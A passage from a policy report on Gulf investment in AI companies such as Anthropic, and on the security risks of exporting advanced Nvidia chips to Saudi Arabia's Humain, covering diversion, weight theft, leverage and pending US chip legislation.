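The distinction is sound for physical control. A government can seize chips on its own territory, but owning shares in a San Francisco company gives it no access to the company's servers. The distinction is weaker for money, because a state can spend its profits on anything, including data centres. MGX's $20 billion gain is now a rough measure of the harm that Amodei admitted. MGX is already working with the French developer Mistral on up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France.

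Amodei's claim that Anthropic needed the money looks less convincing in hindsight. If MGX put hundreds of millions into the February round, Anthropic could probably have raised the same amount elsewhere, since other investors supplied about $29 billion. Amodei could not have known in July 2025 how eager those investors would be. The memo also does not explain why Emirati and Qatari money was acceptable when Saudi money had not been. Anthropic's critics could press that question harder than they have.

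### The charge of a double standard

Biddle (2026) accused Anthropic of a double standard in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, a June 2026 article for The Intercept. A month earlier, Anthropic had written in a policy paper, "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". The company described how the Chinese Communist Party uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, but did not mention that Abu Dhabi, which Biddle calls a "repressive and authoritarian monarchy", owns a stake in Anthropic. The company declined to comment to The Intercept.

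Amodei had anticipated the charge of hypocrisy in his memo. He argued that it is consistent for a company to want a rule that binds everyone and, if the rule fails, to reluctantly do what its competitors do. This is a reasonable defence of taking the money, but it does not explain why Anthropic left its investor out of a paper about authoritarian governments and AI, when disclosure would have taken only a sentence.

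Abu Dhabi's MGX holds shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic's paper leaves out the UAE. Those two facts are enough to support Biddle's charge, but they don't show that Abu Dhabi influenced the paper. Anthropic might have left the UAE out to avoid offending an investor, because American policymakers care most about China, or because the subject was embarrassing. It would help to see whether a passage on the Gulf was cut from an earlier draft, and to compare what Anthropic published about data centres in the Gulf before and after MGX invested.

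### How many votes a Gulf investor has

The claim that Gulf money buys control is easier to test, at least at Anthropic, because the company had to describe its voting rules when it went public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out five classes of shares. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds another special share and uses it to elect a majority of the board.

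Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry the remaining 49.9% of the votes. If MGX held 2% of the Class A shares, it would have about 1% of the votes on most questions, and the founders could outvote it even if every other public shareholder sided with it. Anthropic warned investors that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google hold a fourth class, which has almost no votes. Employees hold a fifth, which lets them vote only on limited matters.

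However, Lichtenberg explains that the co-founders' share follows the split among the Class A votes if most of them cannot agree on how to use it. A large public shareholder could therefore matter while the founders were deadlocked. The founders' share also disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Even then, the trust would choose most of the directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely.

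No Gulf investor can control Anthropic through its public shares under these rules. However, the founders' share has existed only since the listing, so it does not show what contractual rights MGX or the Qatari fund may have had as private investors. OpenAI and SpaceX have different rules, so a finding about Anthropic does not apply to them.

### Influence without votes

Google's relationship with Anthropic shows how an investor can have leverage without votes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that contracts Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 allowed Google to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google's leverage has since shrunk. Its purchase of about $10 billion of shares at the November listing halved the financing Anthropic could still request from it to $10 billion, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After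 the IPO*. Being able to hold back that sum still gives Google leverage. A Gulf fund could try to negotiate its own conditions, which need not concern revenue.

How much this matters depends on how badly the company needs money and how easily it could replace the investor. Anthropic will need a great deal of money. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand in October 2026 against roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy compute. Zinner reported that the listing and a private sale alongside it brought in about $117 billion more, so the company still has to earn or raise most of the total. But other investors are eager to buy. Bloomberg reported that they had ordered close to seven times the shares on offer, so if MGX threatened to stay out of the next sale, Anthropic could probably go ahead without it.

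Gulf investors had more leverage over Anthropic when it was private and Amodei thought it needed them. They may still have more leverage at companies that rely on a few large backers. Humain's 15% of the xAI round would have been harder to replace at short notice than MGX's part in Anthropic's February round. MGX's repeated investments in OpenAI could also lead managers there to rely on further funding from it. Because MGX backs three rivals, it can direct its next investment to whichever treats it best.

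Tech Policy Press argues that the UAE wants its AI investments to make it "indispensable – and untouchable" to allies and adversaries. On this account, the UAE wants companies and governments to believe they would lose too much by quarrelling with Abu Dhabi, so that its officials never have to tell a developer how to train a model. Such influence would leave few traces, which makes the argument plausible but hard to test. It would be easier to believe if a company had dropped a criticism or changed a product after a Gulf investor objected.

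Anthropic's leaders had treated some Gulf money as a security risk, but within about sixteen months its chief executive was telling staff that they needed money from the region. No investor had to demand this reversal, because the prospect of capital was enough to change the company's rule about who could invest. This was influence over Anthropic's fundraising, but reports of the reversal do not show that MGX or Qatar changed how the company builds its models or whom it sells them to. The investors who benefited came from Saudi Arabia's neighbours, and their money reached Anthropic without any visible help from the conference in Riyadh.

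## The security risks of placing advanced AI chips in Saudi Arabia

A data centre in Riyadh gives the Saudi government physical control that shares in an AI company do not, because the centre is subject to Saudi law and Saudi utilities supply its power. If Humain runs the centre, the state also owns the operator. Critics worry most about this part of the Gulf's AI plans. Washington also has the most control over this part, because Humain needs US permission to buy the best American chips.

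### How an export licence works

The exporter, not the Saudi buyer, applies for the licence. The exporter is usually the chipmaker or the company that builds the servers, and it must declare who will receive the chips and what they will use them for. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, decides after consulting other departments, including Defense and State. Whether a chip needs a licence depends largely on its performance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the rules list restricted chips under two classification numbers, 3A090 and 4A090, each with performance thresholds.

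A licence can carry conditions that bind the buyer after delivery. According to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, Humain must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the department will monitor its compliance. The department has not published those requirements, so outsiders cannot check how strict they are. Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at a Washington think tank, supports the exports but called the mandate "vague" in the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). He wants public standards for physical security, cybersecurity and technology leaks to restricted countries.

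Officials can ask for reports and visit sites, but they have no automatic way of knowing where a chip is. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to use mobile networks against chip trafficking, notes that the controls "only govern sales".

### Planned, licensed and installed chips

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, worth an estimated $1 billion according to a Reuters story carried by KFGO. That was 5.8% of the 600,000 Nvidia chips Humain had said earlier that day it planned to buy.

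That ratio slightly overstates the gap. Middle East AI News reports that the 600,000 chips were to arrive over three years and that the companies would split them between Saudi Arabia and the United States, where Humain would need no export licence. If the split were even, the authorisation would cover about 12% of the Saudi half.

In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced about 27,000 more processors, with up to 84 megawatts of capacity. That is 4.5% of the 600,000 and 77% of the number authorised in 2025. The companies plan to start with Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips in the last quarter of 2026 and add its newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The order would fit under the 2025 authorisation only if Humain had used no more than about 8,000 of its allowance, and a newer chip may count as more than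 one GB300.

The number of chips running is harder to establish. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the first Nvidia shipment in December 2025 (Ismail, *HUMAIN receives first shipment of NVIDIA AI GPUs*, 2025). Two months later the company was installing 1,024 Qualcomm accelerators (Ismail, *HUMAIN begins installing Qualcomm AI racks at data center*, 2026). Middle East AI News describes an Nvidia cluster doing work for the Ministry of Commerce as a "small operational fraction" of what Humain has committed to build.

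Humain's recent borrowing also suggests a modest start. In November 2026 the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend the company up to $667 million in two loans, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The larger loan pays for grid connections that could serve up to 1 gigawatt, while the smaller one buys processors for only about 25 megawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). At the October announcement's ratio of chips to power, 25 megawatts would power roughly 8,000 processors.

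The data centres are mostly at an early stage too. Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented xAI's 500-megawatt project in November 2025, according to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Elon Musk and Jensen Huang Announce Supercomputing Projects and Advanced Technologies* (2025). *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) still described the site in the future tense. The project would need about 160,000 processors at the October ratio of processors to power, or 250,000 by Soliman's rule of thumb of 500,000 chips per gigawatt. Either figure is several times what Washington authorised for Humain in 2025.

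Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Neom, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The campus's first customer, the Dutch cloud company Nebius, signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) says operations should begin in phases from the last quarter of 2027, and puts the planned total at 360 megawatts. Another 100-megawatt site, in Riyadh, was still out to tender in October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

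### Diversion and remote access to China

Diversion can mean physically moving the chips to China or a Chinese company using them remotely. There is good evidence of chip smuggling, but through Southeast Asia rather than the Gulf. According to *5G CATS*, US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business in October 2026 on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers had gone to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. The paper also cites an estimate that about $1 billion of Nvidia processors reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025.

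Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China this way, but on 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Senators asked him about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under US investigation. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after learning that the company did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

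Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He blamed a complicated supply chain in which other companies assemble and sell the computers, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). If so, Nvidia's assurances about where its chips go are less reliable than they seemed, both in Saudi Arabia and elsewhere.

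The hearing produced little against Saudi Arabia itself. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand in his opening statement as places where Chinese developers reportedly use American chips remotely (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Humain's defenders can also argue that smugglers rely on obscure resellers, whereas Humain is a conspicuous state company with a few large sites. It still has hundreds of thousands of chips to buy, and it would put all those purchases at risk if it let a few thousand chips disappear.

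That reply works less well against remote access. A Chinese company can rent processors through a subsidiary, upload its data, train a model in Riyadh and download the result. An inspector who counted the chips would still find every one in place. To prevent this, the operator has to know who its customers really are and what they run. That is harder with Nebius, a cloud company that would rent Humain's capacity out again to its own customers.

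Saudi Arabia's links to Chinese technology companies add to the concern. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and Aramco, now a minority owner of Humain, invested in the Chinese model developer Zhipu through a venture fund in 2024. Saudi executives have signalled that they would side with the United States if they had to choose. In May 2024 the head of Alat, a PIF manufacturing company, said it would divest from China if its partnerships there became a problem for the United States. But that promise covered only Alat's investments, so it did not bind Humain, which did not yet exist, and would not stop a Chinese customer from renting compute.

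### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are the files of numbers that training produces. Someone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can usually remove its safeguards. The weights have to be on the servers that run the model, so hosting a frontier model in Saudi Arabia could put them within reach of local staff, intruders and the host government.

There is more evidence that theft of model weights would be hard to prevent than that anyone has tried it in Saudi Arabia. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security for model weights, of which only the top two are meant to protect against states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no company had reached even the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Companies have had two years to improve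 since then, but a host government that controls the site, the power and the local police is harder to defend against than a remote hacker.

The risk of model theft depends less on how many chips Saudi Arabia has than on which models companies run on them. A developer can keep its newest models at home and use the Saudi site for older ones, or for customers who bring their own models. Nvidia's recent chips can also keep a model encrypted while it runs, which makes copying harder. Thieves can attack data centres in Texas too. But if xAI served Grok to the whole kingdom from a local site, it would have to keep copies of the weights there.

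### Leverage over compute and exposure to attack

A host state could also use the data centres as leverage without stealing anything. It could delay a permit, raise the price of electricity or hint that a company's access depended on its behaviour. Humain hopes to supply 6% of the world's AI computing by 2034, according to Fortune (2025). Amazon (2025) announced a plan with Humain for up to 150,000 accelerators in Riyadh, serving customers worldwide. If those plans succeed, companies far from the Gulf could come to depend on the Saudi government's goodwill for their computing.

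For now, Humain probably needs its customers more than they need Humain. Of the 84 megawatts it announced in October, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). A large AI developer could replace 50 megawatts elsewhere, though it would take time. Replacing the xAI site's 500 megawatts would take much longer, so that site, if built, would give the Saudi government more leverage than anything Humain runs today.

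Physical attack is the best-documented danger. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. The Houthi attacks in October showed that Riyadh is within reach too. Humain chose Riyadh and Dammam, on the Gulf coast, for its first data centres, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). Neom, in the north-west, is farther from Iran and Yemen, but the Houthis have fired missiles at Israel, which is even farther from Yemen.

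Companies can limit the damage from a strike by keeping copies of their models and data abroad and moving customers to other sites. Moving customers requires spare capacity, which companies short of compute rarely have. A strike would destroy expensive hardware without handing it to China, so it would matter more to the owners and customers than to US officials worried about diversion. It would also matter to the US government if the American economy or military had come to depend on those sites.

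### Who depends on whom

Soliman defends the exports in his memo. He argues that the United States and China are in a "compute marathon", in which the side with more capacity gets better and more widely used AI, and that America must expand abroad to stay ahead. He says the exports also keep the Gulf "anchored to the American technology stack" and encourage other emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese. He considers the first 35,000 chips a modest number and thinks the precedent matters more.

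The case for selling American chips to Saudi Arabia to keep Chinese suppliers out is fairly strong. A data centre built around Nvidia's chips and software is expensive to convert to Huawei's, and a buyer that wants the next generation of American chips has a reason to obey American rules. If the United States refused every sale, Saudi Arabia would still want AI, and Chinese companies would gladly supply what they could.

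The argument about capacity is weaker, because it depends on what is scarce. A Saudi site adds to total capacity if American companies have chips they cannot use for lack of power, permits or buildings at home. But if chips are scarce, sending them to Riyadh only moves capacity from one country to another. Saudi Arabia may also lack the spare power to relieve America's shortage. Nexithon Technologies argues that the kingdom is short of timely grid connections.

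Many of the same facts support the view that Saudi Arabia depends on the United States. Amin acknowledged in August 2025 that Humain's chip supply depended on "the approval of the US government". Washington has also shown that it will cut off access to AI. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that a producing state can withdraw such access in days, even from allies.

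That order covered models, which a company can switch off from its own offices. The United States cannot easily take back chips that are already running in Riyadh, though it can refuse to supply spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips. Soliman notes that AI chips stay at peak performance for only a short period, so a buyer that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying more. The United States therefore has the most leverage while Humain is waiting for a delivery, and Humain is still waiting for most of the chips it plans to buy.

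US officials may not use that leverage. A government that wants Saudi investment and regards the kingdom as a security partner may be slow to punish a breach. American companies with contracts there would also lobby against a cutoff.

Hancock interviewed Soliman and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another think tank, in November 2026, just after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Soliman called Nvidia's relationship with the Gulf "pretty solid and institutional", because the deals with Humain and Abu Dhabi's G42 rest on agreements between governments. He thought the relationship would lose some momentum without Huang. Winter-Levy expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but to pay more attention to compliance and checks on end use, with "fewer splashy announcements of new deals". He said Huang's personal relationships with Gulf leaders would be hard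 to replace quickly. The board has since reinstated Huang, so Nvidia has those relationships back, but the pressure over compliance has grown.

### The chip bills in Congress

Much of that pressure comes from Congress, whose members want to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott endorsed the three bills on 3 December, the day he questioned Huang (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the plan needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of 4 December, the bills had not become law and negotiators had not released the final defence package.

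The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres, the hardest kind of diversion to detect in Saudi Arabia. Faisal reports that it would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other sales of advanced chips. If the final text extends this to the Gulf, lawmakers could directly stop a sale to Humain. They now have little power over licences, which the executive branch grants.

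The Chip Security Act would do the most to change how officials check on Humain. It would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement and allowed "periodic" on-site audits as one way to meet it. Rehman, who has no legal training, makes the fair objection that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them.

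The MATCH Act restricts the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, so it has little direct effect on Saudi data centres. China objected to all three measures in July, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Without waiting for the vote, Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for US audits. The requirement would presumably cover Humain, which rents out compute.

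In July 2026 the US loosened its rules to give approved organisations in the UAE easier access to Nvidia chips, but Hancock reports no such change for Saudi Arabia.

### What the conference adds

These risks would exist without FII. The Commerce Department authorised Humain's chips hours after the US-Saudi forum in Washington, but the decision was up to officials who answer to the president. FII can bring those officials and Saudi buyers together. At its Miami event, Al-Rumayyan asked for fewer US restrictions, though on PIF's investments rather than on chips. Nvidia has a more direct interest in looser export rules and can pursue them without FII. According to Faisal, it lobbied successfully in 2025, with White House backing, to keep an earlier chip bill out of the defence package.

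FII may do more to help Humain find customers. AirTrunk and Qualcomm announced their Saudi data-centre plans there in 2025, and every new tenant or partner gives Humain a stronger reason to ask Washington for chips. Yet on 22 October, three days after the organisers postponed the 2026 conference, Humain announced both the 84-megawatt plan with Nvidia and its first Neom customer. The partners may have timed the news for the conference, but the postponement did not stop them from announcing it.
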